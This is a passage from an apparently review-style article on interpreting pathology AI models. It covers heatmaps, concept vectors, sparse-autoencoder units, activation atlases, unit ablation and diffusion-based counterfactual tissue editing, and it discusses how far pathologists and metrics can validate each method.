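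Innani and colleagues use separate terms for the two properties. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. They argue that clinical trust requires both, which seems right, but papers often offer only the second. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), for example, pathologists confirmed that a new model's attention maps were consistent with tumor-relevant regions. The paper describes this evidence as qualitative. It also cites as a strength that high attention stays within the tumor core and does not "leak" into the stroma.

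Whether that is an advantage depends on the biomarker. Shamai and colleagues' estrogen-receptor model could make useful predictions from stroma alone, so a map confined to the tumor cells could have hidden much of what the model used. Researchers who choose a mapping method by how well its maps match the tumor will tend to choose one that confirms what they already believed, a kind of confirmation bias that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn about.

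### What a location leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only a location. On the HPV slide, a pathologist examined the tumor border that relevance propagation had marked in red and found many lymphocytes there. Lymphocytes are a known sign of HPV infection in these tumors, so they could plausibly explain the red, but the map does not establish that they do. The model received them together with the tumor cells, stroma and stain in the same tiles. Deleting the tiles can't separate these features either, because it removes them all at once. A simple check would be to count lymphocytes in the tiles that the map left neutral or blue. If they were just as common there, lymphocytes alone could not explain the red.

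A heatmap can also mislead when it highlights familiar features. An accurate heatmap of the tumor that Gustav and colleagues' model wrongly scored as BRAF-mutated might well highlight its lymphocytes and mucus. A pathologist would recognize these as typical of a kind of colorectal cancer in which BRAF mutations are common, and might accept the prediction even though the model would have detected MSI rather than a BRAF mutation.

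When a feature is subvisual, the pathologist may see nothing unusual in the highlighted tiles. The map does not show whether the model detected a subtle feature of the tissue or an artifact of the scanner. A model that relies on staining may still highlight the tumor, because its many nuclei take up a lot of hematoxylin. A map centered on the tumor is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't relying on staining.

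Some patterns have no useful location. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, a paper on testing models with edited tissue images, point out that the evidence for a prediction may be spread over the whole slide, in which case the map highlights everything. Other predictions depend on a combination of features. Lymphocytes might count as evidence only when the slide also contains a certain type of tumor cell, and a map could highlight both without showing that neither would have mattered alone. To address this, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, measure how closely a model's behavior matches rules that people can read, but someone still has to work out what the tissue features in those rules are.

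## Turning what a model has learned into features with names

A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. If the evidence has a name, such as "many lymphocytes" or "fused glands", other people can look for the feature, count it or dispute it. Some researchers build models from structures that already have names, while others train the model first and look for names afterward. A name can mislead by describing a pattern badly or by correctly describing one that the model doesn't use.

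### Measuring known structures first

Researchers don't have to work out names for a model's features afterward if every input already has one. In 2021, a team tried this for melanoma, stomach cancer, breast cancer and two types of lung cancer. Pathologists supplied more than 1.6 million annotations, most of them points marking single cells. For each cancer, the team trained one network to outline tumor, stroma and dead tissue, and another to find five types of cell, including lymphocytes and fibroblasts (cells that make connective tissue). Software combined the two networks' outputs into 607 measurements per slide. They ranged from simple measures, such as the density of plasma cells in the tumor, to measures of arrangement, such as the ratio of lymphocytes to fibroblasts within 80 micrometers of the tumor's edge.

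Linear models then predicted molecular properties from these measurements, and the team tested them on slides from hospitals that had supplied no training slides. The team counted a model as successful only if its AUC was at least 0.6, and the successful models had AUCs of 0.601 to 0.864. The median difference in AUC between the linear models and networks trained directly on the images was 0.065, with the linear models better in some cases and the networks better in others. Those networks learned from small collections of slides, so a foundation model might do better.

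Some names were more reliable than others. In 250 small fields, the software's cell counts had a correlation above 0.8 with the pathologists' consensus for cancer cells and lymphocytes, but only about 0.4 to 0.7 for plasma cells, macrophages and fibroblasts. The software's counts agreed with the pathologists' about as well as the pathologists' counts agreed with each other. Explaining a prediction by "macrophage density" is therefore less reliable than explaining it by "lymphocyte density". Many of the 607 measurements also overlap because they use the same cell counts, so the weight of any one of them in the linear model doesn't mean much.

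This approach suits features that are visible but too numerous to count by eye. It can't find a pattern that nobody thought to measure.

### Testing a suspected feature

A model trained directly on images has no named inputs, but researchers can still test whether a suspected feature affects its output. Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues did this for three models that predict estrogen receptor, progesterone receptor and HER2 status in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021). The image tiles were about a millimeter wide, large enough to show a tumor's architecture.

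The method they used, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), starts with example images. To test "low-grade tumor", the researchers collected at least 100 tiles from areas that pathologists had marked as low-grade, along with tiles chosen at random. They ran both groups through the model and recorded the numbers at one of its inner layers. A linear classifier then learned to separate the groups, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing toward the low-grade tiles, became the concept vector v. For a tile whose numbers at that layer are x, the effect of the concept is

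effect = ∇f(x) · v

Here f(x) is the model's output for a class such as "receptor-positive", and ∇f(x) is its gradient. A positive effect means that moving the tile slightly in the low-grade direction would raise the output. The TCAV score is the share of the class's tiles that have a positive effect. If 400 of 500 receptor-positive tiles have one, the score is 0.8, even if all 400 effects are tiny, because only the sign counts.

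Gamble and colleagues consulted breast pathologists and chose six features to test, including high grade, low grade and lymphocytes within the tumor. Positive predictions for the estrogen receptor were associated with low grade, and negative ones with lymphocytes. Pathologists already knew of both associations, which is some reassurance that the model learned real biology. But the concept vector may also reflect anything else the example tiles shared. If the low-grade tiles happened to contain more stroma, the vector would point partly toward stroma.

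For single tiles, Gamble and colleagues report an AUC of 0.939 for the estrogen receptor, but most of the tiles that counted as not positive had no invasive tumor. On their test set, a model that recognized invasive tumor perfectly but only guessed the receptor status would reach an AUC of about 0.92. The AUCs for whole slides are more informative because every slide contained tumor. They were 0.86 for the estrogen receptor, 0.75 for the progesterone receptor and 0.60 for HER2.

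TCAV can only test features that someone proposes. To look for others, the researchers had a separate network sort tumor tiles into 25 clusters of similar appearance. Five pathologists, who did not know the models' predictions, each described ten tiles per cluster in their own words and filled out a survey of tissue features. Only then did the researchers compare the clusters with the predictions. (Clustering also produced the tumor adipose feature of colorectal cancer.)

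One cluster showed tumor with pools of mucus, and the models mostly predicted that its tiles were negative for both hormone receptors, although other studies have found that mucus-producing breast tumors are usually positive. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the models had too few such tumors to learn from, or that antibody staining varies in this tissue. Either way, naming the cluster helped them find a probable fault that an overall AUC would not have shown.

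They also warn that people tend to see and describe the features they already know. A survey of known features may strengthen this tendency. Hiding the predictions from the pathologists keeps them from choosing a description to fit the expected answer, but doesn't give them words for an unfamiliar pattern. The clusters group tiles by similarities that the sorting network detects, which may differ from the ones the biomarker models use.

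### Splitting an embedding into simpler units

A single number in an embedding may rise with lymphocytes, mucus and a bluish stain, and lymphocytes may change hundreds of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the embedding as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a unit, has one meaning. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported units of this kind, and several groups have since built on this work.

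Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a basic version:

c = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Dc + b

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ cⱼ

In the first line, the autoencoder's encoder turns a tile's embedding x, a list of 768 numbers, into the activities c of 3,840 units. E is a matrix, b and e are lists of trained numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the second line, the decoder produces x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of the matrix D is the direction that one unit adds to x̂. The loss penalizes both errors in rebuilding the embedding and the total activity of the units, and λ sets the balance between these two penalties.

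The penalty on activity can help give units separate meanings. Suppose lymphocytes often produce the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and b is zero. Two units with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with activities of 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. A single unit with the direction (0.8, 0.6) can also rebuild it exactly, with an activity of 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 with two units and 0.10 with one, so training favors a separate unit for a combination that comes up often. But the loss does not measure meaning, so a unit can just as well represent a mixture of tissue features, or a stain.

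*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, June 2026) describes a much larger autoencoder, PICASSO, trained on more than 120 million tiles covering 32 types of cancer. It rewrites each embedding from the foundation model Virchow2 as activity in 40,960 units. For each tile, it keeps the 30 most active units and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing activity. Those 30 units accounted for just over 80 percent of the variation in the embeddings. The remaining variation could contain a faint pattern that matters for some prediction, so the researchers ran several prediction models on the embeddings rebuilt from the units. The predictions hardly changed.

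An autoencoder's units don't come with names. For each unit they examined, Kim and colleagues found the tiles in which it was most active. Two pathologists then looked for a dominant pattern in those tiles and described it in standard terms, such as "dense lymphocytes". For subtler units, the pathologists also viewed computer-generated images in which the unit's activity gradually increased.

A name chosen from the tiles that activate a unit most strongly is only a hypothesis about the other tiles. A stricter test uses new tiles that cover the unit's whole range of activity, including zero. Pathologists mark which tiles show the named feature without knowing the unit's activity, and the researchers check whether the marks predict that activity. If lymphocytes were present in 95 percent of the new tiles with the highest activity but in only 40 percent of those with moderate activity, the name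 "lymphocytes" would describe the unit well only at its highest activity.

### Images made to excite a class

Real tiles make features harder to name because they contain many things besides the pattern of interest. Researchers can instead generate an image that contains little else. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) added a classification layer to the foundation model UNI and started from a random image. They kept the network fixed and changed the image in 8,192 small steps, each meant to raise the score for one class, such as "tumor" or "muscle". The final image is called a class visualization. The same procedure can instead raise the activity of a single unit.

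An activation atlas covers many patterns at once. The researchers ran all the training tiles through UNI and recorded the numbers at layer 14 of 24. A program arranged the tiles on a flat map so that tiles with similar numbers were close together. The researchers divided the map into a grid, averaged the numbers within each square, and generated an image to match each average. The atlas shows which patterns the network represents similarly and how one changes into another. But an average may not match any real tissue, especially if a square contains several kinds of tile.

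Four pathologists then labeled real and generated images. The study reports their agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For nine types of colorectal tissue, pathologists' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on the atlas and 0.31 on class visualizations. If they used all nine labels equally often, two pathologists would agree by chance 1/9 of the time, so a kappa of 0.75 would mean they chose the same label about 78 percent of the time, and 0.31 would mean about 39 percent. For types of cancer, kappa on the atlas was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.11 for fine ones.

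Low agreement is not always caused by the generated images. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues found more overlap in the atlas between classes that pathologists also disagreed about on real tissue. The pathologists chose from a fixed list of classes, so the study tested whether they could recognize known tissue in the images, not whether they could name something new. The researchers also caution that the images depend on the network, the settings and the data, and do not faithfully show how the model reaches a decision.

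### Checking whether the name fits

Raters can agree that a unit has one meaning without agreeing on what it is. In *Histoscope* (2026), two pathologists reviewed panels of tiles for units from colorectal tissue, without knowing how the software had classified the units, and judged 82 percent of the panels to show a single meaning. The software had labeled 38 units as mixed, based on how they related to the diagnostic classes, but the pathologists disagreed with that label for 32 of them, mostly because one tissue feature can occur in several diagnoses. Testing a name requires each pathologist to describe the unit separately, so that a third person can compare the descriptions.

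Another option is to start from names that pathologists already use and look for units that match. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) does this for prostate cancer. Gleason grading sorts tumor tissue into patterns 3, 4 and 5 by the shape of its glands, with 5 the most abnormal. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 units on biopsies, then trained it further on 812 small tissue cores. Three pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands on each core, and the autoencoder's units had to help predict what fraction of the three had marked a structure. The training labels therefore kept the pathologists' disagreements.

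This gave names to 69 units, some of which belong to several sets. To map a structure, the researchers simply added up the activities of its units at each position. They tested the maps on cores outlined by pathologists whose work they had left out of training:

| Structure | Named units | AUC of the map | Range over seven training runs | Units linked most strongly to this structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
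| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 |
| Cords of cells | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 |
| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumor) | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 |

A map can be accurate even if most of its units are misleadingly named. In the row for solid groups, the map had an AUC of 0.943, but only 3 of its 12 units were linked more strongly to solid groups than to any other structure. Cords, solid groups and dead tissue often occur together in aggressive tumors, so the sets for these structures share most of their units. A pathologist could reasonably trust the map to find solid tumor, but should not interpret an individual unit as "solid groups".

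The cribriform map also worked on biopsies from another hospital, with an AUC of 0.849. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.723 to 0.984, because the test set had only 21 patients.

Checking features against gene activity doesn't rely on anyone's eye. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, used 27 tissue sections in which a laboratory had recorded the position of individual RNA molecules. Plasma cells, for instance, switch on a known set of genes, so the RNA shows where they are. The researchers mapped 52 such cell identities. For each of 11 encoders, they trained autoencoders without any gene data and sorted the units into 3,000 groups. They then looked for the group whose activity best matched where each identity appeared in the tissue.

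A group of units that correlates highly with plasma cells may not represent them specifically, because plasma cells and B cells often occupy the same areas. Suppose the maps of the two identities have a correlation of 0.5, and a group of units has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells. If the group represented only plasma cells, its correlation with B cells should be about 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A value of 0.5 would suggest that it also represents B cells. The benchmark, BioScore, subtracts a penalty for such excess correlations. Without the penalty, BioScore matched the 52 identities to only 34 to 43 different groups, so some groups stood for several identities. Adding the penalty raised the number of groups to between 46 and 51.

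Even the best groups correlated only loosely with their identities, with an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.37, depending on the encoder, across the 27 identities that allowed a comparison. A model trained with gene data to predict the same identities from the whole embedding reached 0.33 to 0.54, so the embedding contains information about a cell type that no single group of units captures. For mast cells and three other identities, the correlation was almost zero. Vilars and colleagues could not test fibroblasts because the laboratory panels lacked the right genes. Gene activity also can't confirm a name that describes shape, such as "fused glands".

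Paulo and Belrose, cited by Zafeiriou and colleagues, found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with different units. The prostate maps were still stable over seven runs, except the one for comedonecrosis, and BioScore's ranking of encoders was fairly stable. But different runs can produce equally accurate maps from different units, so these results support naming sets of units more than naming single ones. Before naming one unit, researchers can check whether another run produces a unit with nearly the same direction in D that is active in the same tiles.

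### Switching a unit off

Even a well-named unit may play no part in the prediction. Suppose that a final layer calculates a score by multiplying each number in a tile's embedding by a trained number in the list u, as in the heatmap example. Setting the activity of unit j to zero then changes the score by

change = −cⱼ (u · dⱼ)

where dⱼ is the unit's column in D. With u equal to (−1.25, 1.25), as before, a unit with the direction (0.71, 0.71) has no effect at all, because u · dⱼ is zero. It might be the most active unit in the tile and match "lymphocytes" perfectly, but it would not explain the score. A unit with the direction (−0.71, 0.71) would add about 1.8 to the score for each point of activity.

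Most models are more complicated, so researchers switch units off and see how the result changes. Kim and colleagues did this with a model that finds breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked the units by integrated gradients, a method also used for heatmaps, and switched off the highest-ranked first. Switching off five changed the result from "tumor" to "normal" in more than 80 percent of the images. The most influential unit was active where large tumor cells formed cords and sheets, a pattern pathologists also look for.

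A drop in the score means little without a comparison, because removing any part of the input might disturb the model. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore compared their named units with 20 random sets of unnamed units, matched for size and for how often the units were active. These are the changes in the number of positions that the grading network assigned to each pattern, on 100 slides:

| Pattern | Named units switched off | Change | Range for the 20 random sets |
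|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The grading network clearly depended on the named units, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much their meaning mattered. The 69 named units made up 3 percent of the total but carried about 42 percent of the activity in tumor tissue. The random sets were matched for how often units were active, not how strongly, so switching off the named units may have removed far more of the input than switching off a random set did. Switching off the units for well-formed glands, which belong to pattern 3, had a more specific effect. It raised the number of positions assigned to pattern 4 by 52 percent, which a general disturbance would be less likely to do.

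Shared units also complicate the interpretation. Switching off the five units in the comedonecrosis set removed 65 percent of the pattern 5 assignments, so the network does use those units. But this doesn't establish that it uses dead tissue, because only one of the five was linked most strongly to comedonecrosis, and most of them also belonged to the set for cords.

When several units carry the same information, switching off one may barely change the model's output even if the model relies on that information, so researchers should also try switching off similar units together. Repeated tiles can cause the same problem in the deletion test for heatmaps.

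Switching units off can repair a model as well as test it. Kim and colleagues trained a tumor classifier on images in which tissue folds occurred mainly with normal tissue, then tested it on images in which folds occurred with tumor. Sensitivity fell from 0.990 to 0.612, but recovered to 0.950 when the researchers switched off units linked to folds. However, sensitivity doesn't show whether the classifier also began to label more normal tissue as tumor. The researchers also knew which units to look for, because they had created the link between folds and normal tissue themselves.

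Witte and colleagues tried a similar repair without naming the units. They ranked the units by how well each distinguished between images of prostate tissue made in two different ways, then switched off the highest-ranked units before training a model to predict relapse. On the two familiar kinds of image, the average AUC was 0.684 with the original embeddings, 0.693 with all the units of the autoencoder and 0.696 with 256 units switched off. Most of that small gain therefore came from the autoencoder. On four unfamiliar kinds, the AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.622, but only after the researchers had switched off 3,500 of the 3,840 units, and on one of the four it fell. They leave a rigorous review of the units by pathologists to future work.

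### Influential units without an established name

When Zafeiriou and colleagues switched off every unit named for pattern 4, the model still made about half of its pattern 4 assignments. Some of the evidence for these may come from a known structure that had no set of its own. The rest could come from features that pathologists have not described. These are the most interesting features for anyone looking for subvisual ones, but they are also the ones a familiar name is most likely to misrepresent.

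Kim and colleagues examined a model that predicts mutations in the gene EGFR, which doctors use to choose lung cancer treatments. The model's two most influential units were active in glands with "hobnailing", in which tumor cells bulge into the gland's hollow center. In 530 patients, the units' correlations with the mutation were 0.19 and 0.33, which correspond to about 4 and 11 percent of the variation in mutation status. The researchers call the association previously unrecognized, but pathologists had described hobnail-shaped cells in EGFR-mutated lung tumors before foundation models existed.

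"Hobnailing" may also describe only the part of the pattern that already had a name. When the researchers generated images with increasing activity of the first unit, the surrounding stroma increased along with the glands. When they did the same with the second unit, the cells became longer, darker and more abnormal. Gene data linked the first unit to immune activity and the second to the development of epithelial cells, but the data came from only two patients. To find out how much of the pattern hobnailing accounts for, pathologists could score it on new slides without seeing the units' activity or the EGFR results. If their scores predicted the mutation less well than the units did, the units would contain information that hobnailing does not capture.

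## Editing tissue images to test what changes a prediction

Researchers can test what changes a prediction by editing one property of the tissue in an image, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the model's scores for the two versions. The edited version is a counterfactual image, because it shows how the tissue might have looked if that property had been different. Switching off a unit, by contrast, changes numbers inside the model but doesn't show what the same change would look like in tissue.

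On the HPV slide described earlier, neither the heatmap nor deleting tiles could show whether the lymphocytes at the tumor's border had raised the score. An edit could replace only the lymphocytes with ordinary stroma. If the score then fell from 0.90 to 0.40, the model would be responding to lymphocytes. If it fell only to 0.88, something else would account for most of the red on the heatmap.

That reasoning holds only if the edit changes nothing but the lymphocytes, which is hard to achieve. Two recent systems, MoPaDi and CPathOGen, use diffusion models to draw the tissue. MoPaDi finds an edit that produces a chosen prediction, while CPathOGen makes a requested edit and measures how the prediction changes.

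### How a diffusion model makes and edits tissue

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, software takes a real tile and adds random noise, anywhere from a trace to so much that the tissue disappears:

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε

Here x₀ is the original tile, ε is the noise, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise gets heavier. A network is trained to predict ε from the noisy tile by reducing the squared error. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is 1 and aₜ is 0.25. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 1, or 1.27. If the network predicts the noise correctly, subtracting 0.87 and dividing by 0.5 recovers the 0.8.

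The software makes a new tile by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. The early steps settle the broad layout, such as where the glands are, and the later ones fill in the texture of the nuclei. Developers control the result by giving the network extra information at every step. *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation* (Kahaki, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, used a map of where each nucleus should be, and the network generated tissue to match.

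To edit a real tile, the software first finds the starting noise that would produce it. It can do this with some versions of the procedure by running them backward, because they use no randomness after the starting noise. The software then runs forward from that noise with slightly different extra information. The new tile should resemble the original except in the features affected by that change.

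### Starting from the desired prediction

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, introduced MoPaDi. Its encoder turns a tile into an embedding of 512 numbers, and its diffusion model learns to rebuild the tile from those numbers and the starting noise. The researchers then train a classifier on the embeddings, using multiple-instance learning if the label belongs to the patient. For each slide, they take the five tiles that contributed most to the prediction and move each tile's embedding toward the opposite class:

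ẑ = z + α s d

The direction d is the gradient of the target class's score, α is the strength of the edit, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The diffusion model generates the tile that corresponds to ẑ.

In the three-tile example, the first tile had the embedding (0.9, 0.1), and its evidence for the mutation was −1. The gradient points toward a lower first number and a higher second one. At (0.5, 0.5) the evidence is 0, and at (0.4, 0.6) it is +0.25, so the prediction for that tile flips. Someone has to look at the new tile to find out what each number means in tissue, because the calculation doesn't show this.

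The researchers mainly tested the method on MSI in colorectal cancer. As software edited tiles toward MSI, glands disappeared, solid growth and mucus increased, and a cell-counting program found more immune cells. Edits away from MSI had the opposite effects. Three pathologists reviewed 52 of these transitions and found known signs of MSI. Because they chose from a fixed checklist, the survey could confirm familiar features but was unlikely to reveal a new one. A feature also counted as present if even one pathologist marked it.

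Many edited tiles also changed color, in ways that Žigutytė and colleagues traced to differences between hospitals. To measure how much this mattered, they made two hybrids of each pair of tiles. One combined the original structure with the edited stain, and the other the edited structure with the original stain. The stain's share of the change in score is

stain's share = ½ [(stain only − original) + (fully edited − structure only)]

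Suppose the scores are −4 for the original, −3 with only the stain changed, 3 with only the structure changed, and 5 with both changed. Changing the stain adds 1 point with the original structure and 2 points with the edited structure, so the stain's share is the average, 1.5. Structure accounts for the other 7.5 points of the 9-point rise. In the real data, edits toward MSI raised the score by a median of 8.9, with medians of 7.4 for structure and 1.1 for stain. Structure had the larger share in every patient.

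This is fairly good evidence that the classifier did not depend mainly on color. But "structure" includes everything the stain-transfer program leaves unchanged, including fine texture and sharpness, which can also differ between hospitals. The researchers call the split approximate.

In a test of a lung cancer classifier, the predicted labels of 98.8 percent of the edited tiles switched between the two main types, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, at one edit strength. Some tiles labeled adenocarcinoma after editing still had squamous features that would be unusual in that cancer. The diffusion model may have been poor at removing those features, or the classifier may have given them little weight, which would be worth knowing before anyone used it.

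### Starting from the edit

MoPaDi changes whatever raises the score. For MSI, it changed glands, mucus, immune cells and color together, so its edits don't show how much each would have mattered alone. *CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) tries to separate their effects by choosing the edit first and then measuring how the score changes.

The researchers trained a diffusion model on 1.4 million breast cancer tiles from 1,114 patients. For each tile, a cell-detection program supplied two kinds of control: a map of five types of cell or tissue, and 16 numbers that describe the size, shape, texture and color of the nuclei. To make a pair of images, the software generates a tile from one set of controls, then changes a single control and generates another tile from the same starting noise. Because both tiles are synthetic, any general trace of the generator should be in both, and much of it should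 cancel out when the researchers compare the scores.

Before testing a prediction model, the researchers checked whether the edits had worked, using the original program and two others. Across 1,000 tiles, the correlation between the requested and measured number of cells was 0.91 to 0.95. For the number of cells of each type, it was only 0.53 to 0.61, so an edit to the number of immune cells is less certain to have worked than an edit to the total. When the researchers varied nuclear size in five steps, the typical rank correlation was 1.0, meaning the measured nuclei grew at every step, though not necessarily by the requested amount. The paper's tables don't report whether the other measured features stayed the same.

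The first models they tested predict PAM50 subtypes, which divide breast cancers by the activity of 50 genes. Each model gives a tile four probabilities. The measure of change is half the sum of the absolute differences, so going from (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) counts as 0.2. The table gives the average change for models built on three encoders, followed by the percentage of predictions that switched to another subtype:

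| What changed | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain brightness | 0.17 (39%) | 0.22 (37%) | 0.25 (35%) |
| Rotation of the tile | 0.12 (29%) | 0.08 (15%) | 0.11 (15%) |
| Nuclear size | 0.16 (36%) | 0.19 (32%) | 0.26 (36%) |
| Nuclear shape | 0.18 (40%) | 0.19 (31%) | 0.23 (34%) |
| Number of immune cells | 0.17 (35%) | 0.20 (30%) | 0.26 (36%) |
| Mixing of immune and tumor cells | 0.11 (25%) | 0.12 (20%) | 0.16 (24%) |

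Singhal and Rai divide the average response to the four biological edits by the average response to brightness and rotation. The ratios for the three models are 1.07, 1.14 and 1.28, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to biology than to irrelevant changes. But the ratios exceed 1 only because the comparison includes rotation, which had a small effect. With brightness alone as the comparison, the ratios are 0.92, 0.79 and 0.92, so all three models responded more to brightness than to the average biological edit. There is also no natural way to decide how much brighter a slide must be to match a given change in immune cells.

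The switch rates are for single tiles, and averaging over a patient's tiles would make the predictions steadier. Averaging would help less with staining differences, because a pale slide is usually pale throughout, which would shift the predictions for many of its tiles in the same direction.

To test survival predictions, the researchers gave four models 16 tiles per patient and replaced one tile with an edited one. The effects were small. Changing the number of immune cells had the largest effect in every model, shifting the predicted chance of surviving five years by an average of 2.0 percentage points in a model called PathLUPI and by 0.6 to 1.2 points in the others. PathLUPI was also the most sensitive to biological edits relative to changes in brightness and rotation, yet its concordance index was only 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the UNI2-h model. PathLUPI may respond to immune cells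 too strongly or in the wrong direction, and the measure of change doesn't record direction.

### Edits across a whole slide

Slide-level predictions can depend on thousands of tiles, so editing just one may barely change the prediction. Qin and colleagues designed SCALE to spread an edit across a slide. They use a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 units and pick the unit whose attention-weighted activity increases most from the current class to the target class. They then average the activities of all units over the ten tiles where the chosen unit is most active, and shift the tiles selected for editing partway toward that average. Moving the chosen unit alone often produced artifacts or unrelated changes. The full average gives better-looking tissue but a less specific edit, because the ten tiles may share other features.

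The diffusion model works on a window of 16 tiles. SCALE redraws the middle four, lightly blends the surrounding ones, then moves to an overlapping window that already includes the new tissue. This method removed about 80 percent of the extra color jumps that appeared at window borders when the software drew each window separately.

The researchers tried nine kinds of edit on 134 slides, starting with the tiles that had the most attention. Some predictions changed much sooner than others:

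| Edit | Tiles edited | Probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | about 1% | above 0.9 |
| Normal colon to tumor | about 6% | near 1.0 |
| Normal kidney to tumor | about 25% | near 1.0 |
| Head and neck tumor, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | near 1.0 |
| Head and neck tumor, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

Even after SCALE had edited every tile, the predicted probability that HPV-negative slides were HPV-positive reached only about 0.7. The model may rely on signs of infection that the chosen pattern lacks, or the generator may draw HPV-positive tissue badly. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

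Six pathologists then judged 30 cases without knowing which method had made which image. Two pathologists assessed each case, for a total of 60 assessments. They found SCALE's image more plausible than those made by editing a single unit or by drawing each window separately in 55 assessments, and found that the edited image fitted the target class better than the original in 58. These results are strong evidence that the edits changed the images in the intended direction. They are weaker evidence of realism, because the plausibility question compared SCALE with two methods known to leave artifacts, not with real tissue.

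### When an edit changes too much

A useful counterfactual image should be close to the original and change one concept at a time, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Generators tend to change several concepts together because they learn from the same kind of data as the models they test. If large nuclei usually occur in tissue with little gland structure, a generator used to enlarge nuclei may also remove some of the glands. A change in the model's score could then come from the larger nuclei or from the loss of glands.

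*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that using a standard method to strengthen an edit to a medical finding in chest X-rays also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. Controlling the attributes separately reduced these side effects. Tissue has many attributes that nobody has listed, though, and developers can't hold those fixed. Singhal and Rai acknowledge that properties outside their controls may change.

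Edits can also produce tissue that could not exist. After MoPaDi edited tiles from tumor to normal, some had an incomplete basement membrane, the thin layer beneath normal epithelium. A CPathOGen user could ask for much larger nuclei at unchanged positions in a tile without room for them. A model's response to such an image may be real but have no bearing on any patient's slide.

### Why looking real is not enough

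The hardest fault to detect is a change too faint for anyone to see. A color tile 512 pixels wide contains 786,432 brightness values. If changing any one of them by one step out of 256 moved a model's score by 0.00001, changing them all by one step in the right directions would move the score by 7.9. That is about as much as MoPaDi's typical edit, but the tile would look the same. People who want to fool an image model use its gradient to find such changes. MoPaDi also follows a gradient, but its diffusion model limits the result to images that resemble tissue.

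SCALE has a related weakness. Embeddings from UNI2-h guide its generator, and the prediction model processes the generated images through the same encoder. Any detail that UNI2-h encodes could therefore affect both the image and the score, whether or not a pathologist can see it.

Realism tests can't rule this out. Four raters in the MoPaDi study, three pathologists and one trainee, judged 41.7 percent of the synthetic tiles to be real. In an earlier test in *DiffInfinite* (2023), pathologists distinguished real from synthetic images with 63 percent accuracy, and experience made no clear difference. Such results show that the synthetic tissue has no obvious faults. But a pathologist who approves an edited tile has checked the features that pathologists use, and the model may have used a subvisual feature instead.

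Synthetic tissue can look better than real tissue, so a model could respond to the absence of flaws found in real images. *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025) reports a blinded review of 120 images in which the generated ones tended to match or exceed the real ones in quality.

Software can compare real and generated images on features that people miss. The usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the average and spread of embeddings from two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more similar. CPathOGen's best FID was 36.7, compared with 16.4 between two sets of real tiles, so its tissue was measurably different from real tissue. The standard FID uses a network trained on everyday photographs, which may not capture details that matter in pathology. Kahaki and colleagues replaced that network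 with pathology encoders in FID and similar measures. One measure of variety then correlated at 0.61 with how well a program outlined nuclei, compared with 0.07 before the change. All these measures describe whole sets of images, so they can't show whether a particular edit changed only the intended feature.

Several checks can test individual edits:

- **Rebuild the tile without editing it.** In MoPaDi's colorectal data, the similarity between UNI2 embeddings before and after rebuilding averaged 0.84, where 1 means no difference. Rebuilding alone therefore changes the image in ways an encoder can detect, and the rebuilt tile is a fairer baseline than the original.
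- **Blur or compress both versions slightly.** If the visible edit survives but the change in score disappears, the score probably depended on fine detail.
- **Make an unrelated edit of the same size.** It should have much less effect than the edit under test.
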